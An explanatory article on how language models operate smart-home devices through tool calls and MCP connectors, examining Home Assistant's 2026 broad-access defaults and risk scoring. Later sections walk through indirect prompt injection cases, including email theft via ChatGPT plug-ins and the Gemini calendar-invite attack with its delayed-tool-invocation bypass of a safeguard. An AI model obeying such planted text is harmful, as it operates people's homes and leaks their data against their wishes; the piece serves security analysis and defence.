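# Language models that control physical devices: how they are connected, what they are permitted to do, and the risks of unvetted integrations

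## How a language model operates a device

A language model takes in text (newer ones also take images and sound) and writes text in reply. Text alone cannot switch a lamp on or off, so companies and hobbyists put another program between the model and the lamp. The model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a *tool call*, and the program turns it into a command that the device accepts. A program that gives the model access to an outside service or device is a *connector*, though vendors also call it a plug-in, integration, skill or server. Through connectors, language models now switch lights, set boilers, read cameras and drive robots. Many of these systems are *agents*, in which the model repeatedly writes a tool call and reads the result until it has no more calls to make.

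The risks depend on who wrote the connector, what it is permitted to do, and what else the model reads while operating the device. An ordinary command shows where each of these factors matters.

### "Turn off the kitchen light"

Home Assistant is open-source software that runs a smart home from a computer in the house. At first, its users could chat with a language model, but the model could not control their devices. Release 2024.6 let models from Google and OpenAI operate the home, according to Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home*.

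When the owner asks for the kitchen light to be turned off, Home Assistant sends the model the request along with standing instructions, a list of tools and, as its code shows, a plain-text overview of the rooms and devices. The devices appear as *entities*, each a single thing that can be controlled or read, such as a lamp, a lock or a temperature sensor.

Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's parameters and their types. The description is intended to steer the model, and it does. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* warns owners who turn their own scripts into tools that, without a good description, the model will not be able to identify the script as available or determine when to use it.

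The tool for switching things off has the name HassTurnOff. The instructions in the 2024 code of Home Assistant advise the model to pass just the device's name and its domain, "domain" being the project's word for a class of entities such as lights or locks. Slightly simplified, the model then writes this:

```json
{
  "name": "HassTurnOff",
  "arguments": {
    "name": "Kitchen light",
    "domain": "light"
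  }
}
```

At this point the model has only produced text, and the kitchen lamp is still on. Ordinary software controls the lamp. Home Assistant reads the call, checks the arguments against the schema and runs the tool's code, which sends the command to the lamp. Home Assistant then returns the result to the model as data, and the model writes a sentence for the owner to read or hear. If the tool fails, Home Assistant returns an error describing the problem, and the model can try again with different arguments. Home Assistant's sample code for developers allows up to ten such rounds.

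The schema check catches malformed calls, such as one with a missing parameter or a number where a word should be. It can't catch a call that names the wrong device, such as the bedroom light, because that call is well formed. The 2024 instructions also, oddly, tell the model to use HassTurnOn to lock a lock and HassTurnOff to unlock it. The call above would unlock a door if it had a lock's name instead of the lamp's and "lock" instead of "light", provided that the owner had made the lock available to the model.

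### Over the home network or through the maker's cloud

A command can take two quite different routes from the connector to the lamp.

Under local control, a hub in the house sends commands directly to the lamp over Wi-Fi or a short-range radio standard. The commands never leave the building, and they still work when the internet connection is down. Someone who wants to interfere has to gain access to the home network or the hub.

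Under cloud control, the lamp stays connected to a server that its manufacturer runs. The connector sends its request to that server, with proof that it acts for the owner's account, and the server relays the command to the lamp. The owner can reach the lamp from anywhere without setting up remote access, but the manufacturer's server controls who can operate it. A flaw in the server's checks may expose every customer at once, whereas a flaw in a hub exposes only the homes where somebody can reach that hub.

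Where the model runs is separate from how the device is connected. A model in a distant data centre can operate a lamp that has only a local radio link. Home Assistant's setup guide, *Model Context Protocol*, notes that Anthropic's assistant Claude connects from the cloud even when the owner uses the desktop app, so the owner's Home Assistant hub must be reachable from the internet. The guide's example for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses an address on the home network and does not need access from the internet.

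### Plug-ins, function calling and MCP

The arrangement is only a few years old. OpenAI introduced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, a developer supplied a machine-readable description of a web service, and ChatGPT placed the documentation of the plug-ins a user had enabled in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers. OpenAI withdrew these plug-ins a year later. According to a notice on its developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, new conversations with plug-ins would end on 19 March 2024 and existing ones on 9 April. In June 2023, OpenAI also introduced function calling, which let developers describe their own functions to a model and get structured calls back. This set the format of a call for OpenAI's models, but developers still had to write a separate connector for each combination of assistant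 and service. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered an open standard to solve this problem, and the standard spread quickly. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The *host* is the application the person uses, such as Claude. It creates one internal *client* for each outside connection. The *MCP server*, at the other end of the connection, is the program that offers tools and carries out the calls. A server may run on the user's machine or on someone else's.

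The exchange follows the same loop as before. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result or an error. If the owner of the kitchen light uses Claude, Home Assistant is the server and Claude's application is the host.

Two design choices in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) affect safety. The first is that the host keeps the full conversation, while each server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. The host therefore controls consent and anything that passes between servers. The second is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", with the host handling the complicated work. Someone with very little experience can therefore build a working server in an afternoon, but it may not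 be safe.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets stricter rules for servers than for clients. Servers must validate every input, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their output. Clients "should" ask the user before sensitive operations and show what they are about to send, and a human who can refuse a call "should" be present. In technical standards, "should" means a strong recommendation that an implementer may decline.

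### Signing in

A server that controls devices in someone's home has to establish who is sending each request, which is called *authentication*. Deciding what that party may do is *authorization*. A system can authenticate correctly but fail at authorization, as when a heating company's server correctly identifies a customer but lets that customer adjust a neighbour's boiler.

MCP servers that check their callers usually do it with an *access token*, a string that proves to a service that its holder may act for a given account. The client obtains the token through OAuth, a widely used sign-in standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without handing over the password. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant that meets a server for the first time. Its steps run as follows:

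1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to the authorization server that it trusts, which is the service that issues tokens.
2. The assistant sends the user there. The user signs in and agrees to the access.
3. The authorization server gives the assistant a one-time code, and the assistant exchanges the code for a token. To do so it has to reveal a secret whose fingerprint it sent at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code alone gains nothing.
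4. The assistant attaches the token to every later request, and the server checks it every time.

Dissanayaka, an architect at the software company WSO2, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. A Home Assistant installation does both jobs, since the owner signs in to Home Assistant itself.

A token of this kind works for whoever holds it, so a thief can send requests that "appear legitimate" to the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol therefore requires each server to reject tokens issued for other servers. Otherwise, the operator of a dishonest weather connector could try to control the heating with the token it received. Tokens can also carry a limited scope, such as permission to read but not to change anything. This applies *least privilege*, the rule that a program receives only the permissions its task requires.

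None of this establishes that the owner wants a particular command carried out. Dissanayaka points out that the user consents once, when the token is granted, and that the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. A valid token on a request to open the garage shows that the agent is allowed to open it, but not why it is doing so. Sign-in is also optional, and *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, reports that many implementations omit authentication.

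### Four places to set a limit

An owner or developer who wants to restrict what a model can do with a house has four places to do it.

1. The tools on offer. Home Assistant built its first interface for models on the smallest of its existing ones, which could control devices and answer questions about them but could not create automations or do administrative work. Safety was only part of the reason. The developers had also found that models, small ones especially, get confused and make wrong calls when the interface is large.
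2. The devices that the model can see. An owner can make the lamps available and leave out the front door.
3. The rights of the account behind the token. If the account has no permission to open the lock, the service refuses the request, whatever the model wrote.
4. Confirmation, a step in which a person must approve an action before the software carries it out. Home Assistant tells its users that Claude will ask for permission before it calls any tool.

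The account's rights are the strongest of these limits, because ordinary software enforces them and the model's text cannot alter them. The choice of tools and devices works the same way if the connector refuses calls to anything outside the list. If the connector only leaves a lock out of the text the model reads, a model that guesses the lock's name may still be able to operate it. Confirmation depends on a person reading the screen, and a person who approves thirty lamp commands a day will probably approve the next request without much thought.

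A sentence in the model's instructions such as "never touch the lock" is a request that the model may well follow most of the time, but nothing in the connector enforces it, so it belongs in none of the four places.

Home Assistant lets the author of a tool label it as read-only or destructive, and treats an unlabeled tool as destructive. A client that receives these labels over MCP must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server, because whoever wrote the server also wrote the labels.

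### One stream of text

An ordinary program can keep commands and data apart. A calendar application that displays an entry reading "delete everything" deletes nothing, because it treats the entry only as data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the owner's request and the results of earlier calls as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but these measures only change how likely a model is to follow an instruction in a given part and do not guarantee that it will ignore one.

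*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this. An attacker puts an instruction into something the model will read as data, such as an email, web page or calendar entry, and the model follows it. The attacker needs only a way to get text in front of the model, not a password or access to the home. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about these attacks, described an early demonstration against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the pages open in a user's browser. Researchers showed that text planted in one of those pages made the chatbot try to trick the user into revealing personal information.

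Bing Chat in that demonstration could only talk, but a model with tools can act on the planted instruction. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes the first working case Willison had seen. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT fetch a web page through a plug-in called WebPilot. ChatGPT followed instructions on the page, used a second plug-in, Zapier, to fetch the latest emails from the user's Gmail account, and then sent the data out by requesting another web address through WebPilot. Both plug-ins worked as designed. The harm came from combining, in one conversation, a plug-in that brought in a stranger's text with one that could reach something private. If the second plug-in controlled a door lock instead of a mailbox, the same sequence would have a physical result.

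OpenAI reported in its plug-in announcement that its own testers had found ways to use plug-ins for prompt injection and for sending fraudulent email if the company released them without safeguards.

Text can also enter through the connector itself. According to OpenAI's developer changelog, ChatGPT reads instructions supplied by an MCP server and uses them alongside the tool descriptions. These instructions help a model combine tools correctly, but they also let the author of any connector write text that the model will act on. *Tool poisoning* is the abuse of this ability, in which a tool's description or output contains instructions meant to steer the model towards something the user did not ask for.

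### Connectors that nobody has checked

An *unvetted connector* is one that people use before anyone other than its author has checked it for security. The term does not imply bad intent, and many unvetted connectors surely work as their authors hoped. Iqbal's *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAIs ChatGPT Plugins* likewise starts from the premise that a platform should not implicitly trust plug-ins, because third parties write them.

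Integrations are vetted to different degrees. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* describes a review that an app must pass before it can appear in the public directory. Some plug-ins there also carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which follows a review for quality, reliability and usefulness, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. Those criteria do not include security, and the company adds that the badge does not replace an organization's own security review.

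Integrations outside the directory may get no review at all. A ChatGPT user can add a custom MCP server by pasting in its address, choosing a sign-in method and selecting "I understand and want to continue". OpenAI also offers a tool that builds a plug-in from a description in conversation. The person who asks for the plug-in is then the only one who could have checked it, and may never have read the code.

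When a device does the wrong thing, the cause may be an attacker's instruction, a bad connector or a mistake by the model. An attacker can inject an instruction through a calendar entry or a web page, even when the model and the connector are both working properly. A bad connector may be malicious, or its author may have forgotten to check which user's boiler a token gives access to. A better model does not fix a bad connector, because a stranger can send commands to it without going through the model.

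A model can operate a device wrongly without being attacked. Home Assistant's developers explained in 2024 that a model works by predicting the next word, that the prediction can be wrong, and that the model presents wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Their example was an automation that asks a model whether the current song is country music and skips it if so. They described the impact of hallucinations in this case as low, but that assessment covers only the music player, where an error means a song is wrongly skipped or played. The same error rate would be more serious in a system controlling a boiler in January.

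The cause of a wrong action matters because different causes need different remedies. An owner who reads a confirmation request will catch a command for the wrong lamp, but not a connector that displays one action and performs another, because the owner sees only the displayed action.

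## Home Assistant: from chosen devices to all tools by default

Home Assistant, which the non-profit Open Home Foundation looks after, can control devices from many manufacturers. In Clubic's *J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée* (October 2026), a journalist describes a typical installation, with his Philips Hue and WiZ bulbs, Dreo heaters, smart plugs, robot vacuum and various sensors all in one application.

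In 2024, a language model connected to Home Assistant could access only the devices that the owner had chosen for it. By late November 2026, a new installation of Home Assistant's MCP server gave an agent access to every device by default.

### The list of exposed entities

Home Assistant has a built-in assistant called Assist, which people can speak or type to. Release 2024.6 let language models control the home through the interface that Assist already used. That interface works from a list of *exposed* entities, which the owner selects on a settings page. In Home Assistant's 2024 code, the model's tools and its overview of the house both depend on this list. If the owner has exposed nothing, the model gets no overview and is instead instructed to tell anyone who wants to control a device to expose some entities first.

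Release 2025.2 added an MCP server, which let outside applications such as Claude use the same interface. The list of exposed entities also applied to these applications.

The Clubic journalist ran into this limit when he connected Claude to his house. He first gave Claude his installation's local network address, which failed because Claude connects from the cloud. He then tried the remote address from his subscription to Nabu Casa, the company that sells remote access to Home Assistant. He could sign in, but Claude found no MCP server. An address ending in `/api/mcp/assist` finally worked, but Claude still found no devices until he exposed three office lamps in the settings. Claude could then read their state, and it switched all three off and on without needing the name of each.

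Assist and outside agents share the same list, which is a weakness. An owner who exposes the boiler so that the family can ask for more heat by voice also exposes it to Claude. But the list is easy to understand because it consists of devices, and an owner can see in a minute whether the front door is on it.

In September 2025 Home Assistant presented this kind of choice as setting it apart from large technology companies. According to its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), owners could leave the AI features off, or use them but keep AI away from anything "mission-critical". They could also run everything locally, so that no data left the house.

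### A server that takes one click

Before October 2026, to connect an agent, an owner had to add the MCP integration, pick which parts of Home Assistant to expose, and work out which address to give the agent. Home Assistant's *2026.10* (2026), the notes for the 7 October release, called this "a bit of a hunt". That release put the MCP server on a settings page called AI, where the owner can switch it on with one click and copy its addresses.

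The release also changed the defaults for new servers, which now expose everything Home Assistant offers, "including anything added later", and accept only administrator accounts. Owners can change both settings without removing the integration.

Connections in the other direction, where Home Assistant uses tools from other programs, also became easier. Since version 2026.10, Home Assistant discovers programs that run their own MCP server and asks the owner to confirm the connection. A patch three days later added the program's name to the title of that dialog, which helps the owner decide whether to allow the connection.

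Two news sites reported the new default. Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison* explained that new installations give access to all the "LLM APIs" in Home Assistant. Home Assistant's *LLM* defines an LLM API as a set of tools that a model can call. Clubic added that ChatGPT and Claude would not be able to control the whole house immediately, because the permissions configured in Home Assistant still limited which devices they could reach. Punto Informatico's *Home Assistant semplifica l'accesso all'AI, i rischi da conoscere* gave the same reassurance, but its Italian text follows the French almost sentence by sentence, so it does not independently confirm Clubic's report.

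The reassurance does not hold for the server that Home Assistant documented on 23 November 2026. That server has two built-in sets of tools:

- *Device control* reads and controls the entities that the owner has exposed. It is the successor to the arrangement of 2024.
- *Home Assistant*, a set with the same name as the program, can read all entities, logs and history. It can also list and reload integrations, and it can perform any action. Only administrators can use it.

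In Home Assistant, an "action" is anything the system can be told to do, such as turning on a light or sending a notification. The "Home Assistant" set includes a tool named Call action, which can carry out any action regardless of the list of exposed entities.

It is unclear which release added this set. The 2026.10 notes describe the MCP server without mentioning the set, so 2026.11, published on 4 November, is more likely. According to SmartDomotica's *Home Assistant 2026.12 in beta*, version 2026.11.3 was in use on 25 November, so the documentation from two days earlier belongs to the 2026.11 series. However, the Clubic journalist wrote at the end of October that the server offered several interfaces with different capabilities, and an earlier date would explain why 2026.10 already restricted new servers to administrators.

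The press reports were wrong when they appeared if the set arrived in October, or became wrong a few weeks later if it arrived in November. In the November case, owners who had accepted the October defaults received the wider access through a routine update, because those defaults include anything added later. Home Assistant does not support MCP notifications, which a server can use to signal to an agent's application that its tools have changed, so the application receives the longer list the next time it requests one.

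The reassurance was already doubtful for some houses on 7 October. Release 2026.10 added a tool set for KNX, a wiring standard for lights, blinds and heating that is common in larger buildings. These tools let an agent read the history of messages on the building's wiring, and read and write values there directly. The messages go to KNX "group addresses", which are not Home Assistant entities, so leaving an entity off the exposed list may not keep an agent away from the equipment it represents.

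### Settings, addresses and older installations

The server has one main address, `/api/mcp`, and the owner can change four settings for it.

| Setting | New installation | Installation that predates the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Expose all AI tools, including sets added later | On | Off |
| Choose individual tool sets | Available once "Expose all" is off | The owner's earlier selection stays |
| Require an administrator account | On | Off |
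| Read-only | Off | Off |

An owner can switch off the administrator requirement if the main address offers only Device control. If the address also offers the "Home Assistant" set, Home Assistant requires an administrator account regardless of the setting.

Older installations keep their narrower settings so that a software update does not break them or change what the owner selected. For example, an agent that signs in with an ordinary account would lose its connection if the update required an administrator. This approach is sensible, but two owners running the same version of Home Assistant may have given their agents very different powers. Owners who delete the integration and add it again, which is a common way to fix a faulty connection, also get the wider defaults without intending to, because the new copy counts as a new installation.

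Each tool set also has its own address, to which none of the settings apply. The Clubic journalist found the Device control address, `/api/mcp/assist`, by trial and error. It offers only the exposed entities and works with an ordinary account. The "Home Assistant" set's own address always requires an administrator account and is never read-only.

This arrangement makes it easy to choose a narrow set of tools, but also easy to grant full access by mistake. An owner might switch the main address to read-only, then copy the "Home Assistant" address from the same page and paste it into Claude. The settings page would still show read-only as on, but Claude could perform any action in the house.

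### Four devices, one kind exposed

In this example, a house has lamps, a boiler, a front-door lock and a camera connected to Home Assistant, but the owner has exposed only the lamps. The table shows what an agent can do under three configurations. In the last two, the main address offers both built-in tool sets.

| | Device control only | All tools (the default) | All tools, read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
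| Lamps (exposed) | Read their state and switch them | Read their state and history and switch them | Read their state and history |
| Boiler (not exposed) | No access | Read its temperature and history, change the target temperature or turn it off | Read its temperature and history |
| Lock (not exposed) | No access | Read its state and history, lock or unlock the door | Read its state and history |
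| Camera (not exposed) | No access | Read its status and history, disable its motion detection | Read its status and history |
| Logs and integrations | No access | Read logs, list and reload integrations | Read logs and list integrations |

Under the default, the owner's decision to expose only the lamps has almost no effect. It limits the Device control tools to the lamps, but the agent can still use Call action on the boiler, the lock and the camera.

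The entries for the default are based on the phrase "any action", which covers everything in Home Assistant's *List of available actions*, including pressing a button entity, adding an event to a calendar and disabling a camera's motion detection. A device can still have its own limit. For instance, if a lock requires a PIN with every unlock command, the agent needs the PIN too. Google's connection for outside agents blocks them from unlocking doors, according to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*.

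The read-only setting removes Call action, the tool for reloading integrations, and the Device control tools that operate devices. The agent then can't turn off the boiler or open the door, but it can still read about every device in the house, including the ones that the owner never exposed. The history of a lock shows when people usually leave and come home. Home Assistant can also track people's locations. In *2026.10*, Nijhof (2026) advertises a map of where everyone has been. A burglar would find this information useful, and an agent that can also send email could pass it on.

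Read-only mode also depends on the labels that authors give their own tools. The labels are probably reliable for the two built-in sets, which the project wrote. For a set that comes with a third-party integration, the owner has to trust that its author labelled every tool correctly.

In the narrowest configuration, the main address offers only Device control and is read-only, so the agent can see whether the lamps are on but can do nothing else.

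### The case for wider access

In the 2026.10 notes, the project justified the new server mainly by convenience, since the old procedure took several steps and was easy to get wrong. The broad defaults are consistent with its 2024 essay on AI agents, in which Home Assistant argued that users own their data and can decide what happens to it, so the software should offer powerful interfaces on which anyone can build anything, with "no constraints". On this view, the software should respect an owner's decision to connect an agent to their own house.

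There is also a practical argument for wider access, judging by what the tools can do. Suppose the boiler stops reporting its temperature overnight. With Device control and only the lamps exposed, an agent cannot tell that there is a boiler. With the "Home Assistant" set, it can find the time of the last reading in the history, look for an error in the logs and reload the boiler's integration. Home Assistant's *Reload config entry* describes reloading as a quick way to recover an integration that has stopped responding, without restarting the whole system. Someone with no technical knowledge could get the heating back by describing the problem in ordinary language.

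The Clubic journalist's experience supports this argument. He had hoped an AI model would make Home Assistant less of a chore, because he often had to dig through menus to create an automation or find a setting. The narrow address gave him a pleasant way to switch three lamps on and off, but he pointed out that Assist, Alexa and Siri could already do that. Access to a few exposed devices is fairly safe, but it leaves out most of what a language model could add to a voice assistant.

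Owners who want more than the official server offers can also install an unofficial one, such as ha-mcp, which has optional tools for editing Home Assistant's files, according to PyPI's *ha mcp dev*. If the official server were too limited, some people would install something like this, and Home Assistant's developers would have no control over its quality.

### The case against it as a default

These are good reasons to offer the "Home Assistant" set, but much weaker reasons to switch it on for everyone. One click could just as easily have started a server with only Device control, and a second click could have added the rest. That would have removed the "hunt" that the developers complained about and followed the principle of least privilege, because an owner who wants to switch lamps by chatting with Claude does not need an agent that can unlock the door.

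A wider set of tools makes the model's ordinary mistakes more harmful. Under Device control, a model that picks the wrong device can only pick another exposed one, so in the example house it would switch the wrong lamp. Under the default, the same kind of mistake could turn off the boiler while the owner is away in January. The project argued in 2024 that giving users real control over their homes helps limit the damage from hallucinations, and the list of exposed entities was a good example of such control. A longer list of tools also makes such mistakes more likely, as the developers found with their first interface.

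The wider set of tools also exposes the agent to more text written by other people. Release 2026.10 added a connection to iCloud calendars and reminders, and one of Home Assistant's actions fetches calendar events. Anyone who can send the owner an invitation may be able to put text into that calendar. An agent under the default settings could therefore read a stranger's text and operate the lock in the same conversation, which is the combination that indirect prompt injection requires. If the agent had only Device control and access to three lamps, an injected instruction could at worst turn off the lights.

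Confirmation gives limited protection here. An owner can tell Claude to stop asking before it uses a particular tool, and a single tool, Call action, controls every device. The permission applies to the whole tool, so someone who selects "always allow" while switching lamps has also approved opening the front door. To stay safe, the owner would have to keep confirmation on and check which device each request is for.

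Integrations can add their own sets of tools, and by default each new set becomes available to an agent that the owner connected earlier. mobiFlip's *Home Assistant* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the project stopped accepting most new integrations into Home Assistant itself and began directing developers to its Marketplace, where they can publish without waiting for approval. An owner who installs one of these integrations for a new lamp may not realise that it can also give the agent new tools.

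The server is off until the owner enables it, the owner has to sign in as an administrator, and every one of these settings can be changed. Clubic's October article advised readers to expose only the functions that the assistant really needs. This is good advice, but following it takes some understanding of tool sets, and the one-click server is meant for people who found the old procedure too difficult. They are the least likely to change the settings afterwards.

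An owner can remove the whole "Home Assistant" set or make the whole main address read-only, but no documented setting lets an agent diagnose and restart the boiler while blocking its access to the front-door lock. The 2025 promise that people could keep AI away from mission-critical things therefore still holds for those who use Device control, but no longer for those who use the wider set.

### An administrator's token in the cloud

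The administrator requirement is a partial safeguard. It prevents a guest or a child with an ordinary account from connecting an agent to the whole house, but it also means that every agent connected under the default settings acts with the rights of an administrator.

The owner therefore loses the protection that an account with limited rights would give. The 2026.10 release extended this protection for MQTT, a messaging system that many smart-home devices use. Publishing an MQTT message now requires an administrator account, and a request from anyone else fails with the error "Unauthorized". An agent with an administrator's token passes this check.

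The token also leaves the house, because Claude uses it on Anthropic's servers. Even if every device is controlled locally, the home's security then also depends on Anthropic and on the owner's Claude account. Someone who broke into that account could try to use the connector without knowing the Home Assistant password.

Theft of the token could be worse. The documented settings restrict what each MCP address offers, but not what the token can be used for. Tokens in Home Assistant have traditionally carried all the rights of the account and worked with Home Assistant's other interfaces. If that is also true of the tokens that agents receive, a thief could bypass the MCP server and its read-only setting by sending commands through another interface as an administrator.

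Giving the agent a separate, ordinary account reduces some of these risks. The account works with the Device control address, and someone who stole its token could not administer the system. However, Home Assistant has long allowed ordinary accounts to operate most devices, so the stolen token might still open the lock. A separate account also makes the agent's behaviour easier to follow, because Home Assistant associates each call with the user who made it. If the agent signs in as the owner, its commands look like the owner's.

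It also makes the agent easier to remove, since the owner can delete its account without affecting anyone else's. The patch of 16 October 2026 included a fix that revokes a user's refresh tokens, the long-lived credentials an application exchanges for new access tokens, when an owner removes that user. The fix suggests that some credentials had previously outlasted their accounts, so deleting an agent's account may not have been enough to end its access.

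The beta of release 2026.12 added another protection and renamed Nabu Casa's remote access Home Assistant Link. SmartDomotica reports that owners can require every device that connects through Link to present a client certificate, a digital identity document stored on the phone or computer. With this requirement on, a thief who had only the token could not connect. It would probably block the cloud agent too, because the documented steps for connecting Claude and ChatGPT do not include a certificate. The option is off by default, and owners have to set up the certificates themselves.

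## The calendar invitation that made Gemini operate a home

In 2025, three researchers in Israel used calendar invitations to make Gemini, Google's assistant, switch the lights, start the boiler and raise the shutters in a Tel Aviv flat. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes these attacks and eleven others, including deleting appointments, leaking emails and starting a video call. Nassi works at Tel Aviv University, Cohen at the Technion and Yair at SafeBreach, a security company. They presented the work that August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

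This was a controlled demonstration, and the researchers attacked only their own Gemini accounts. They used indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that Gemini would read. Google had built the assistant and its links to the calendar and the home, so the attack did not need an unvetted connector.

### From the invitation to the boiler

Gemini can read a calendar and operate a home because one language model directs several specialised agents. That model, the *orchestrator*, responds to the user, plans the steps and passes each step to an agent with its own tools. The Google Calendar agent can list, create and delete events. The Google Home agent, which the researchers reached through Gemini's mobile app, operates lights, thermostats, locks and other devices.

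Google had tried to keep these agents apart. Only the orchestrator could launch an agent, so the Calendar agent could not call the Home agent. Each agent kept its working text private and returned only its output. But the Calendar agent's output is a list of events, including titles written by whoever sent the invitations. The attacker's words therefore reached the orchestrator as part of a normal answer.

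In general terms, the attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add the event before the victim has responded to it.
2. The victim asks Gemini what is on this week. The Calendar agent returns the titles, including the attacker's.
3. The orchestrator now has the attacker's text in its context. The instructions are to do nothing yet, and to operate a device once the victim makes some ordinary reply.
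4. Gemini answers the question about the calendar, and the victim says "thanks".
5. The orchestrator follows the planted instruction and calls the Home agent, which operates the device.

The study describes one result as opening the windows, but according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), smart shutters rolled up from four windows in the flat's living room and kitchen.

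### Why the attack waited for a "thanks"

The attack had to delay opening the shutters because Gemini generally did not call certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted data, as Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains. Embrace The Red is the blog of Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had earlier used two ChatGPT plug-ins to steal a user's email. He calls his way around this safeguard delayed tool invocation, and had already described it in 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*.

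The method works because the safeguard checks only whether outside text comes in and a sensitive tool is called in the same turn. When the victim asks about the calendar, outside text comes in, but Gemini only writes a summary. It calls the Home agent in a later turn, when the victim says "thanks" and no new outside text comes in. The attacker's text is still in the conversation, and the model treats "thanks" as the user's own instruction to go ahead.

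In February 2025 Rehberger published an attack in which a document made Gemini store false facts about the user in its long-term memory, again after a delay. He had reported the underlying technique to Google more than a year before he reported the memory attack. Google rated the memory problem low in both likelihood and impact. That rating was perhaps defensible for a false nickname, but the same delay worked on any tool Gemini could call, including the one that controlled people's homes.

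Rehberger proposes requiring the user's approval for every sensitive tool call once untrusted text has entered a conversation. This would have stopped the attack, because the invitation's title was untrusted no matter how long Gemini waited before acting. It would also be inconvenient, because someone who asked about their email at breakfast might have to approve every command to a lamp for the rest of that conversation.

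### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

Nassi and colleagues group their scenarios by how far the attacker gets. The mildest attacks change what Gemini tells the user in one conversation. Others plant something in its long-term memory, misuse the agent that read the attacker's text, launch a different agent, or open another app on the phone. The three attacks on the home launch a different agent, since Gemini reads the attacker's text through the calendar but acts through Google Home.

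The researchers rated the scenarios using an adapted version of ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They scored each attack's impact on the victim's money, daily operations, safety and privacy, and used the worst of the four scores as its overall impact. They calculated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks.

Nearly all the attacks got the same likelihood score, 2.5, which is the average of six ratings. The researchers say an attacker needs a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day of preparation (3), and can attack at any time (3). The victim has to do something routine, such as asking about meetings (2). Scores of 2.4 or more count as "very likely". Phishing scores lower, at about 2.2, because the victim also has to type in a password or card number.

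A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk level. The last column below gives the researchers' estimate of the risk after a developer adds the defences they propose.

| Scenario | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video of the user through Zoom | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking emails | Critical | Medium |
| A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
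| Leaking details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler | High | Low |
| Switching the lights | High | Low |
| Abusive messages to the user | High | Low |
| Finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Downloading a file to the phone | Medium | Very low |
| False information in long-term memory | Low | Very low |

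The study's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but ten of the fourteen scenarios do, which is 71%. The published figure fits eleven out of fifteen, so the researchers probably counted the Zoom attack twice, once by calendar and once by email. They describe their own experiments for only eleven scenarios. Rehberger had already demonstrated the false memories, and the researchers argue that the demonstrated techniques would allow the phishing and the worm. They carried out all three home attacks, so none of this affects those results.

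"Very likely" is a misleading label, because the six scores measure how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it. They also leave out some things an attacker needs. A stranger with only an email address does not know whether the victim has a connected boiler or has linked it to Gemini. But sending the same invitation to thousands of people takes hardly any extra work, and some of the attackers the researchers have in mind, such as a spouse or a former friend, would know what is in the home.

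Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, disputed one of the assumptions, telling Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that they had demonstrated some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles instead. That reply does not fully answer Wen's objection to the home attacks, because the study describes email versions of the Zoom attack and the email leak but only calendar versions of the home attacks. Still, Captain (2026) reports in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* that Google Calendar often puts invitations on the schedule as soon as they arrive.

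The dispute makes little difference to the ratings. If a stricter setting lowers the score for opportunity from 3 to 2, the average falls to about 2.3 and the likelihood drops from "very likely" to "likely". The rating for the windows then falls from critical to very high, and the rating for the boiler stays at high.

### The boiler and the window in an empty house

Nassi and colleagues rate the operational impact of all three home attacks as minor, because the user can reverse the action without special effort. Their other ratings vary by device.

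| Impact | Windows | Boiler | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Negligible | Minor | Minor |
| Operational | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Safety | Severe | Moderate | Moderate |
| Privacy | Critical | Negligible | Negligible |
| Overall (the worst of the four) | Critical | Moderate | Moderate |

The "minor" rating doesn't affect the overall result, since only the worst rating counts. It is still worth testing, because readers may be tempted to dismiss the whole subject on the grounds that anyone can turn a boiler off again.

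That is true of someone who knows the boiler is on, but in an empty house there may be nobody to notice. When they discuss money, the researchers say an owner who is away could take hours or days to find out. The delay makes it even harder to work out what happened, because the boiler starts after a "thanks" and the invitation may have been in the calendar for a week.

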